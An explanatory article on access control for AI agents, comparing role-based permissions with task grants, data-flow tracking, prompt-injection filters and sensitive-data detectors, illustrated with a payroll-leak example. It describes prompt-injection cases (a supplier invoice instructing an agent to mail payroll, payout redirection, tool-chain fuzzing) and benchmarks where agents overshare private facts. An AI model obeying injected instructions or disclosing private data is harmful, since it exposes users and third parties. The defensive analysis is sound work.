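# Role-based access control for AI agents with data-flow tracking across a workflow session, compared with prompt filtering

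## How permitted steps can add up to a data leak

Role-based access control (RBAC) limits what people can do in a computer system by attaching permissions to roles, such as "finance analyst", and assigning those roles to people. Many organizations now also give access to AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal set by a user. Ordinary RBAC checks each request separately, so an agent can leak sensitive data through a series of steps that its permissions allow individually.

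One response is to extend RBAC so that a restriction on a piece of data follows the data through everything the agent later does with it. Another is to inspect text entering or leaving the model and block whatever looks malicious or sensitive. The first approach has no standard of its own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists INCITS 359-2012, a 2012 document that predates language-model agents, as the current RBAC standard. "Agent-aware RBAC" is only a descriptive term for a combination of ideas from research on information-flow control, taint tracking, stateful authorization and agent identity.

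### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop, whereas a chatbot takes a question and returns an answer. The agent's model receives a goal, picks an action, and uses the result to pick the next action, until the task is finished. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, treats this loop as an agent's defining feature. The action is usually a tool call, which is a single request to a program outside the model, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model writes the tool's name and the arguments (which file, which recipient, what text), ordinary software executes the call, and the result is added to the text the model works from. A workflow session is all of this activity for one task, from the user's request to the last effect, including anything that helper agents do.

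No one fixes the order of an agent's tool calls in advance. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainFuzzer* that the model chooses both the tools and their arguments at run time, so two runs of a similar request can take different paths. They generated a step-by-step prompt for each of 200 plausible tool chains, asking the agent to call the tools in order, and ran each prompt ten times. Even with these instructions, the agent completed the intended chain in only 27% of runs. Some failures came from missing files or badly filled arguments rather than a change of plan. Automatic repair of the prompts raised the figure to 95%, but ordinary users don't repair their prompts to produce a target sequence.

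Data can pass between tool calls directly, when a later tool takes a value from an earlier result, or indirectly, when the agent saves something to a file or database that another tool later reads.

All this makes it hard to decide in advance what an agent should have access to. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that the plan is often incomplete when a user delegates authority. They describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and can process them locally or use a hosted service. Either route produces the report, but the hosted route also discloses the records to another party, and permission for one route need not cover the other.

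### Role-based access control

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set out the model that most later work takes as its base. It has four sets:

- Users (U), who in the basic model are people.
- Roles (R), which are job functions, with the authority that goes with them.
- Permissions (P), which are approvals to perform some kind of operation on some object, such as reading the payroll table. In this model permissions only grant; none of them forbids.
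- Sessions (S). Each session belongs to one user for its whole life and has some of that user's roles active.

Two relations connect the sets. UA ⊆ U × R records who holds which role, and PA ⊆ P × R records which permissions go with which role. A session has the permissions of all its active roles put together:

perms(s) = ⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every role r active in session s

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the access decision as a function called CheckAccess. The function takes a session, an operation and an object, and allows the request if any active role in the session has permission for that operation on that object. Nothing else affects the decision. An RBAC session holds a list of active roles but no record of what the user has already read.

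Sandhu and colleagues recognized this limit and treated control over sequences of operations as outside the scope of RBAC. They gave the example of a purchase requisition that must go through several steps before it becomes an order, and suggested layering other controls on top of RBAC. They also said the concept of a user could include "intelligent autonomous agents", though they had robots and computers in mind.

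RBAC has one mechanism for restricting combinations, called dynamic separation of duty. An administrator names a set of roles and a number n, and no session may have n or more of those roles active at once. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a cashier who may also act as cashier supervisor, but only after dropping the cashier role, which forces the cash drawer to be closed. Putting an agent's payroll access and email in separate roles that exclude each other works poorly. If the agent can switch roles during a task, dropping the payroll role does not remove the salaries from the text the model is working from. If it cannot switch, it cannot email a payroll summary to the head of finance, which the organization presumably wants it to do. This second problem is over-blocking, the refusal of an action that the organization would permit.

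### The payroll example

Suppose a finance analyst's agent has a role that lets it read the payroll table and send email. An outside supplier asks what the company's engineers cost, and the analyst tells the agent to reply. The agent looks up the pay of two engineers, $88,000 and $94,000, writes "the two engineers average $91,000", and emails that summary to the supplier.

| Step | What the agent does | Permission required | Result |
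|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads two rows of the payroll table | Read payroll | Allowed |
| 2 | Writes the sentence with the average | None, since this is not a tool call | No check takes place |
| 3 | Mails the sentence to the supplier | Send email | Allowed |

Both decisions are correct under the policy. The analyst's work requires reading payroll and writing to suppliers, so withdrawing either permission would stop legitimate work. The organization objects to payroll information reaching a supplier, but neither permission covers that. To refuse step 3, the check would need information about step 1, such as a record, kept outside the model, of the most sensitive data accessed in the session.

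Step 2 adds another difficulty, because the email contains only an average that the model computed from the two salaries in the table, not the salaries themselves. Anyone who knows that one engineer earns $88,000 can still work out the other's exact pay by doubling the average and subtracting $88,000.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, gives two more examples of permitted steps that together leak data. The first combines a file reader with a program that sends web requests. Each passes its own security check, but together they can post an internal document to an outside server. The second involves no outside party. An agent takes results from a database tool that handles Confidential data and passes them to a planning tool cleared only for Internal data, a lower level.

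Lahjouji and Colaco use the term compositional leakage only for two or more releases that each comply with policy but together disclose something that none of them discloses alone. The payroll email is a single release, so in their scheme it is closer to a policy violation, in which the right data goes to the wrong recipient. The distinction matters little for permissions, because a check that looks at each call separately misses both.

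### Leaks without an attacker

Nobody in the payroll example is malicious, since the analyst made an ordinary request and the agent tried to help. Several research groups have tested whether agents behave this way.

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on business workflows in areas such as healthcare, finance and recruiting, with harmless requests and no tampering. For each case, it recorded which private facts, such as salaries, each tool needed and compared that record with what the agent sent. On the 1,150 synthetic workflows, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the task, but they also overshared, most of all in free text. When a private fact could have gone to a tool that didn't need it, the agents disclosed it about 51% of the time in support tickets and 35% of the time in handoffs to another team. The agents never saw the record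 of what each tool needed, so they had to infer it from the task, as would an agent with permissions but no further guidance.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests the situation closest to the payroll email. The agent has to gather material from simulated office tools and pass it to a named recipient, and the material mixes entries essential to the task with entries the recipient should not see. Across nine models, the share of cases with at least one sensitive disclosure ran from 15.8% to 50.9%. Agents generally disclosed less to outsiders than to colleagues, but the rates for external recipients still ranged from about 8% for GPT-4.1 to 46% for Grok-3 and Qwen-2.5 32B. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest overall rate but also conveyed only 53% of the essential material, so it probably disclosed less partly because it passed on less of everything. These models are no longer the newest,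 and the disclosures were judged by a language model that agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time.

Newer models do not clearly do better when the sensitive fact has to be pieced together. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about non-compete clauses. It concludes that the user may be looking for a new job and includes this in a report to the user's manager. On 1,000 such tasks, six models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash disclosed the sensitive conclusion 88.6% of the time on average. The researchers built every task so that the tool results needed to finish it also contained the pieces of the secret. The figure therefore measures how often models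 disclose the conclusion when the pieces are present, not how often this happens at work.

Telling the model to protect privacy reduces oversharing somewhat. In a small test of 20 everyday requests, *ToolMinimize* (2026) found at least one unnecessary sensitive item in 81% to 88% of tool calls under default prompts. With the privacy instruction, the best of three models overshared in 36% of calls and the worst in 76%. All four of these tests use invented data, and real-world rates are unknown, but the results suggest that an agent's own discretion is not a reliable control on step 3.

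### When there is an attacker

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads text in data and treats that text as an instruction. A supplier's invoice could contain an instruction to mail the whole payroll table to an outside address.

A prompt filter is a classifier or rule set that inspects text entering or leaving a model and blocks what looks malicious or forbidden. It might well catch the line in the invoice, but the analyst's request contains nothing malicious.

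A sensitive-data detector searches text for items such as identity numbers, names or keys, and masks or blocks them. The sentence about the two engineers contains no such item. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, argues that checks on finished output cannot show how an aggregate was produced.

Attackers can also exploit combinations of tools. Wu and colleagues looked for such cases by fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program many altered inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. They tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, with 998 tools in total, using GPT-5.1 as the model. Their system first located tools whose inputs could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command or a database query. It then worked backwards to find other tools whose outputs could feed into them, wrote prompts that led the agent to call each chain of tools, and planted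 malicious content at the start of the chain. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed more than one tool.

Schneider and colleagues cite these numbers in support of checking whole chains of tools. They are good evidence for that, because tests of single tools would have missed most of the flaws. They are less relevant to the payroll case, because all 365 vulnerabilities involve hostile input, from a malicious user in 225 cases and from untrusted content in the other 140, and the harm is typically something like the execution of an attacker's code. The ratio also depends partly on how one counts vulnerabilities. The system found only 199 tools with a dangerous operation, so some of the 365 must be different routes to the same weak tool.

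Much of the evidence on defences against injection comes from one benchmark, AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a set of user tasks, such as paying the bill in a certain file, and a set of injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment and hides the attacker's instruction in data that the agent will read along the way. With 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, this gave 629 pairs in the first version. Three scores come out of it:

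- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent solves the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Ordinary code determines each of these by checking the environment afterwards, for example to see whether the money moved. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool it too.

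AgentDojo is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applied it to 13 models from six providers. The benchmark has grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so scores from different years do not always refer to the same test. AgentDojo counts an attack only if the agent carries out the injected task. If the payroll email were a user task in AgentDojo, sending it to the supplier would count as a success for the user and not as an attack.

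## Prompt filters and sensitive-data detectors

Inspecting text is the easiest way to add protection to an agent, because a prompt filter or sensitive-data detector can sit in front of an existing agent without any change to its model, tools or permissions. Accuracy varies greatly between products, and between the kinds of text a single product checks.

### How a prompt filter works

A filter can check the user's message and the other text an agent takes in, which includes tool results, retrieved documents, messages from other agents and notes it saved earlier. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends checking each of these in *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, and warns that teams most often forget content retrieved from outside. Its overview, *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, places organizations that check only user messages at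 the lowest of five maturity levels. A filter can also check the model's output, for example against a list of forbidden topics.

Most filters are small language models that their developers have trained to sort text into harmless and malicious. For the result of a tool call, the process runs like this:

1. Ordinary software passes the result to the filter before the agent's model receives it. If the text is too long for the filter, the software cuts it short, or splits it into segments and keeps the highest score.
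2. The filter computes a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the text resembles the attacks in the filter's training data.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold, commonly 0.5. If the score is higher, the software drops the result, or stops the task and asks a person.

Recall is the share of real attacks that a filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. Raising the threshold for flagging a text lowers both. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports results for an open filter called PIGuard. At its default threshold, PIGuard flags roughly three-quarters of the tool results in AgentDojo that contain an injection, but also 20% of the harmless ones. With a threshold high enough to lower the false-positive rate to 1%, it flags only 2% of the injections.

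AWS's filtering service can either block text or return a score and let the application decide. AWS recommends blocking suspected attacks even when the score is low, because the possible harm is severe. On the same page, AWS warns that false alarms erode trust and push teams to weaken their filters or switch them off. Blocking at low scores therefore suits only filters that rarely raise false alarms, and many filters raise them often.

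### Measured accuracy of prompt filters

Liu tested fifteen filters on the kind of text that agents read. AgentDojo includes a correct series of tool calls for each user task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and collected 339 harmless tool results from 97 tasks. Liu then planted AgentDojo's attacks in the simulated data, reran the calls, and counted a result as injected if it differed from the clean version. He did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and also used BIPIA, an older collection of attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

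The table shows six of the filters. The two false-alarm columns use each filter's default threshold. The three recall columns use a threshold that holds false alarms to 1% on the relevant benchmark.

| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
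| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The share of tasks stopped is higher than the share of results flagged because a task has several results, and one false alarm is enough to stop it. False alarms often involve ordinary text. For example, PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had changed.

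A filter's good score on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will do well on another. PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks that Liu used for testing. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between its training data and those benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on attacks planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a filter works on text whose form resembles its training data. False-alarm rates are more consistent across benchmarks. Filters that flagged many harmless results on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too. An organization can therefore get a useful indication of how often a filter will raise false alarms by running it on harmless tool results from its own agents before deploying it.

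Some of the same filters perform differently on other text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested filters on documents that a system retrieves to answer a question. A ProtectAI filter had 89% recall with 7% false alarms. Meta's older Prompt-Guard-86M had 90% recall but flagged 69% of harmless documents, since manuals and how-to pages are full of instructions. Llama Guard 3 1B, a general safety filter, did little better than chance.

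*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports a similar cause for a filter's false alarms on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Technical instructions accounted for 30% of these false alarms, and discussion of security or software platforms for another 26%. An agent handling an IT department's email would regularly encounter both.

Giving filters more context has had mixed results. Liu asked two general-purpose language models whether each tool result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The models caught between 54% and 78% of injections at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is respectable but below the best dedicated filters. One small filter performed worse when it was also given the user's request, a use its documentation does not cover.

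Published figures can also depend on what counts as a detection. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a defence for a common standard that connects agents to tools. One run of one configuration had 94.77% recall and an 11.70% false-positive rate under one convention for classifying the system's decisions as "flagged" or "not flagged", but 0.80% recall and a 1.51% false-positive rate under another. Neither pair of figures shows that the system referred 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer.

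All the attacks Liu tested come from fixed public collections. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have defeated published filters, so Liu treats his detection rates as upper bounds.

### What a 1% false-positive rate means in practice

Suppose an organization's agents make 10,000 tool calls in a month, and 10 of the results contain an injection. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless results. If its recall is 82%, the best figure for AgentDojo in the table, it will also flag about 8 of the 10 injections. About one in 13 of these 108 alarms will be real.

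The general formula for the share of alarms that are real (the filter's precision) is

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of results that contain an attack. Here r = 0.82, f = 0.01 and p = 0.001, which gives 7.6%. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one false alarm in roughly 1,200 harmless results.

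A 1% false-alarm rate per tool call also interrupts more than 1% of tasks. If each task involves ten tool calls and false alarms occur independently, the chance that a task has at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The filter would wrongly interrupt about 96 of the 1,000 tasks in the example, or fewer if the false alarms clustered in a few tasks.

This is why *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) treats a very low false-positive rate as a condition for using a detector. Some filters may already meet it. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but with so small a sample its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 0.9%, and it flagged 0.7% of the harmless τ-bench results. Wolf Defender and Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 harmless τ-bench results. This is better evidence, although those results come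 from a simulated shop and airline with very regular data.

### How a sensitive-data detector works

The simplest detectors look for patterns, such as sixteen digits, with or without spaces, for a payment card number. Many other numbers have sixteen digits, so the detector can then apply a checksum, a calculation that valid numbers satisfy and most random numbers fail. The Luhn check, used for payment cards, doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. For example, the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. One random number in ten also passes, so the check removes most accidental matches but not all.

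Detectors can also use nearby words as evidence. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector from Cisco for twelve kinds of personally identifiable information (PII), such as passport and bank account numbers. An email address is recognizable from its form alone, but the paper's definitions count a string of digits as a bank account number only if the text mentions banking or payments. The definitions would also leave the card number above unlabeled if the text called it an order number.

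Names and street addresses have no fixed form, so detectors find them with named-entity models, which are language models that mark the stretches of text referring to people, places and so on. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, which has eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model estimates how likely it is to begin, continue or end an item in each category, to be a whole item by itself, or to be ordinary text. A second step chooses the most plausible consistent sequence of labels, so that an item cannot end before it begins. Users can adjust this step to mask more or less text. Presidio, an open-source tool that began at Microsoft, combines patterns with a named-entity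 model.

### Masking, blocking and replacing

When a detector finds an item, the surrounding software can mask it, which replaces it with a placeholder such as "PERSON" and lets the rest of the text through, or block the whole message. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* suggests masking most kinds of data and blocking messages that contain passwords or private keys. It also warns against masking too broadly, because users will find ways around a filter that ruins the output.

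In data protection, tokenization replaces each sensitive item with a stand-in and keeps a private table matching stand-ins to originals. *CAMP* (Panjwani, 2026) describes a version for conversations with an outside model. The software replaces each real name with an invented one, uses the same invented name throughout the session, and restores the real name in the model's reply. The outside model never receives the table. *SurrogateShield* (2026) uses a similar method, and in a test with 1,124 queries, no known personal value reached the outside model in its original form.

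Replacement works well for values that an agent only passes along, such as a name or an account number, but poorly for values used in calculations. CAMP replaces salaries with random figures in a realistic range. If it replaced the two engineers' salaries with $81,000 and $97,000, the model would calculate an average of $89,000. That figure appears nowhere in the table, so the software could not replace it with the true average. The salaries would stay secret, but the supplier would receive a wrong number, and the error might go unnoticed.

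### Where to scan

Scanning only the agent's final answer misses data that leaves through other outputs. AWS recommends sending every output through the same filter, including messages to other agents, memory writes, and logs. Scanning tool-call arguments is just as important, since step 3 of the payroll example is a tool call, not an answer to the user.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested pairs of agents on tasks in healthcare, finance, law and general business, giving them private facts that the tasks did not require them to share. In a set of harmless scenarios, a scanner on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48% to 1%. Leaks through messages between the agents and through their shared memory stayed at 31%, because the scanner never received that text. In a separate sample, agents sent private facts to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending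 on the model. The models date from 2024, so current rates may differ, but a scanner that checks only the final answer would also miss newer models' leaks through other routes.

Moving the scan to memory and messages between agents helps. In a trial with 120 scenarios, redaction reduced leaks in those channels from 31.5% to 2.4%. The task success rate also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where one agent legitimately needed data from the other. The test favoured redaction because the software used the benchmark's list of private fields and who could receive each one. A real detector usually has to recognize sensitive data without such a list.

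### Measured accuracy of sensitive-data detectors

Detectors can be excellent at finding clean, structured items. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Presidio found every social security number and IP address. The pattern-based part of the system in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) scored 100 out of 100 on emails and 95.5 on bank cards. Free text is harder. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran OpenAI's detector on 32 benchmarks and found it strongest on emails and phone numbers and weakest on names and addresses. Text full of numbers causes false positives. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), only a quarter of what Presidio flagged was personal data, because it mistook so many ordinary numbers for identifiers.

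| Text | Detector | Recall | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic multilingual text (PII-Masking-300k) | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 98% | 94% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Passwords and keys in program code (CredData) | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 97% | 75% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Synthetic medical consultations (SPY) | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 82% | 32% | Uppala |
| Financial documents in English (Gretel) | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 49% | 64% | Uppala |
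| Maths tutoring | Presidio | 75% | 25% | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |

The rows are not strictly comparable. De Bourcy and colleagues count individual tokens, whereas Uppala requires the detector to mark exactly the right stretch of text. SPY labels only data about the person asking the question, so a detector that correctly finds someone else's name loses precision. The financial result is still worrying for anything like payroll, because the detector found formatted account numbers but missed information in ordinary prose, such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits.

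De Bourcy and colleagues found that recall for phone numbers was 92% when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before the number, and 32% when the number stood alone. Tool arguments often contain only a value with no surrounding text, so this drop in recall could matter more for agents than for chat.

Some of the most sensitive information has no standard form. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the items in its high-sensitivity group, which includes health, religion and criminal offences, while GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. On partial mentions, such as an initial and surname or the last four digits of a number, Presidio found 2% and the two language models found 78% and 84% respectively. A general-purpose language model is much better at detecting this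 kind of material, but it is also slower and more expensive.

Low false-alarm rates matter here as well. Hsu and Berlin set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly reported a given category in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At those thresholds, their detector found 92% of the social security numbers in one benchmark and NVIDIA's found 49%. The limit applies to each category separately, so with twelve categories the false alarms could add up to 120 in 10,000 messages.

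These results depend on who wrote the labels. Hsu and Berlin's detector found only 24% of the social security numbers when the same output was scored against the benchmark's original labels, which include many strings with no supporting context. In a request not to forget "your YV9022888", for example, the string is labeled a passport number although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. On *PIIBench* (2026), which combines several datasets and requires exact matches, Presidio's recall was just 13%. An accuracy figure for a detector is therefore close to meaningless without the dataset and the matching rule.

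### What text inspection does well

Filters and detectors don't require an organization to classify its data first, which is an advantage because sensitive items turn up where no one would think to put a label. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a public collection of chatbot conversations about programming and found 34 distinct API keys, which are credentials for online services, in 84 conversations. Users had pasted the keys in, and some still worked. A detector can catch such a key in an ordinary chat message and can also attach a sensitivity label to it for later checks.

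These detectors also need only modest computing resources. Hsu and Berlin's detector takes about 20 milliseconds per message on a graphics processor and uses a third of a gigabyte of its memory. OpenAI's Privacy Filter can run on a laptop, so an organization can check text without sending it to another company. An organization could add either detector much faster than it could classify its databases and write rules for every tool.

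### Text does not show where it came from

The payroll email would pass a prompt filter. It would also pass the detectors described above, because salaries are not among the eight categories in OpenAI's Privacy Filter or the twelve in Hsu and Berlin's detector. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that leaks are hard to detect more generally, because 82% of those they classified were rephrased rather than copied, such as a statement that an account balance "exceeds $50,000" instead of the exact figure.

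An organization could add its own category for pay, and the detector might well flag the email. It would also flag a job advertisement with a salary range, or the payroll summary that the head of finance is supposed to receive. The sentence about the two engineers would be harmless if the figure came from a published salary survey. However accurate it is, a detector that receives only the text cannot tell these cases apart, because they differ in where the number came from and who will receive it.

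A filter that checks messages one at a time can miss identifying information spread across several. Panjwani describes a user who gives a banking assistant a name, a city, an employer and an income in four separate messages. Each looks harmless alone, but together they may identify the person.

Many rules about data depend on this kind of history. DAPLab's example is a rule that a published statistic must combine data from at least a certain number of people. The payroll email mentions that there are two engineers, but if the agent had written "our engineers average $91,000", the text would not show whether the figure covered two people or two hundred. *Data Flow Control* (2026) therefore defines data safety by the records from which a database result was derived, not by the result's wording.

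A more capable judge does not necessarily solve this. DAPLab gave two frontier models a US tax rule that limits deductions for business meals, along with a database operation and its results, and asked whether the operation broke the rule. Half of the ten operations in each test did, and neither model scored above 50%. GPT-5.5 reached that score by rejecting every operation. The tests were small and covered one rule, but the models had more information than an ordinary output scanner does. They still lacked a record of which receipts had contributed to which deductions.

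## Giving an agent a role of its own

When an agent requests payroll records from a database, the database has to determine whose permissions apply. Many agents log in with their user's credentials, so the database handles the request as if the user had typed it. An organization can instead give the agent its own account, assign that account a role, and attach the user's name to every request.

### Borrowed credentials and the confused deputy

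Letting an agent borrow a user's permissions takes little effort, because every system already recognizes the user. But people's roles are a poor fit for an agent's tasks. In Cisco's example, an agent has to buy a laptop for a new employee. If it borrows the new employee's permissions, it cannot look up the budget or use the purchasing tools. If it borrows the finance manager's role, it can buy the laptop, but it can also read confidential forecasts, vendor contracts and the payroll.

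Borrowing also makes it harder to find out what happened, because the logs may show the analyst's name whether the analyst or the agent acted. Microsoft warns of investigations in which the logs show which tool an agent called but not who authorized the call or under which role.

Another common shortcut is a single service account that many agents share. Banerjee (2026), in *Shadow AI Does Not Read Your Org Chart*, describes this as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. If the shared account can read payroll, one of the analyst's colleagues who has no access to payroll can still get a salary by asking the agent, because the database checks only the agent's account. The underlying mistake is failing to pass on the user's identity with each tool call, which AWS lists among its common anti-patterns.

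An agent with borrowed credentials can become a confused deputy too, but here it benefits whoever wrote the text it reads. The supplier cannot open the payroll table, but if the agent follows a hidden instruction in the supplier's invoice, it does so with the analyst's permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way around authorization, not only as a weakness of language models.

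Popular software for building agents does little to prevent this by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call, such as the account to be paid, are acceptable. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. A separate program that compared the account with a list of approved ones refused the same call. The demonstration started from a fixed malicious call, so it shows what happens once an attacker has fooled a model, but not how often attackers manage to fool one.

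### Three limits on every request

Giving the agent its own role does not solve the problem alone, since the shared service account in Banerjee's example has a role too. The check also has to consider the user and the task. One way to do this is to allow a request only if three sets of permissions all contain it:

effective permissions = P(role) ∩ P(user) ∩ P(task)

P(role) is what the agent's own role permits, and P(user) is what the person who started the task may do. P(task) is the task grant, a set of permissions for that task alone. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a design from the network-security company Cloudflare that computes the intersection of these three sets when a task begins.

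Suppose the analyst's company has one finance assistant for several departments. The analyst asks it to answer the supplier's question about what engineers cost. The company has written a single task grant for all supplier queries, many of which are about contracts or unpaid invoices.

| Permission | Agent's role | Analyst | Task grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read staff payroll | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
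| Email suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay invoices | No | Yes | Yes | Removed by the role |
| Read supplier contracts | Yes | No | Yes | Removed by the analyst's permissions |
| Email all staff | Yes | Yes | No | Removed by the task grant |

Each of the three limits blocks something the other two would allow. The agent cannot pay invoices, even though the analyst can, and it cannot use its own access to contracts to show the analyst anything the analyst may not see.

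This rule can also block legitimate work. In the laptop example, a new employee has no access to the budget, so an agent that the employee starts has none either. Someone with budget access has to start the task, or the organization has to make an exception and give the agent a narrow purchasing permission that the employee lacks. Agents that serve several people at once are even harder to handle. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, restricting the agent to what both may see makes it less useful to Alice. Silverlock doubts that anyone can yet build a complete solution for shared agents.

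To apply the rule, a service must identify both the agent and the user. The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard lets software trade an access token for a narrower one that identifies both the user and the program acting for them. Banerjee recommends combining it with SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running copy of a program its own short-lived cryptographic identity. In Silverlock's design, the token expires when the task ends and works only with a key that the model never receives, so an attacker who tricks the model into revealing the token still cannot use it.

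Microsoft also recommends a similar design, in which the agent keeps one identity, with a named human owner and a minimal role, and gets extra permissions only for as long as a workflow needs them. Each role matches a small unit of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", instead of a department. Cisco calls its version task-based access control and describes it as an addition to RBAC. All three companies sell security products for agents, and their recommendations include no measurements of how well the designs work.

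### Writing the task grant by hand

An organization usually has roles and user permissions already, but it has to create a grant for each new kind of task. It cannot leave the choice of privileges to the agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

The most predictable method is for a person to write the grant. In Silverlock's example, a nightly task that reconciles accounts may collect a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk about certain problems and post a summary to one finance channel, all within ten minutes. The person writes this template once and every night's run uses it, so the number of templates grows with the kinds of task rather than the number of runs. An administrator who sees in the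 logs that a permission has gone unused, or that a missing one keeps causing failures, can change the template for future runs.

This suits repeated work. The analyst's request is closer to a one-off, and a general template for supplier queries will include permissions that a given query doesn't need.

### Deriving the grant from the plan or the request

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, derive the grant from the agent's plan. Online services such as Gmail already group their functions into scopes, which are the permissions that an app asks for when a user connects it. The agent submits a list of the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks for the least powerful set of scopes that covers them. If x(v) is 1 when scope v is selected and 0 otherwise, the problem is to

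minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that at least one selected scope covers each planned call

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can permit more functions than choosing scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan needs functions 1 and 2, and the service offers scopes that permit {1, 3}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 6, 7}. Choosing call by call gives the first two scopes, which together permit five functions, but the third scope covers both calls and permits only four. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions are available through more than one route.

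MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. In one example, the user wants to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, the user sees a request for permission to delete messages and can refuse.

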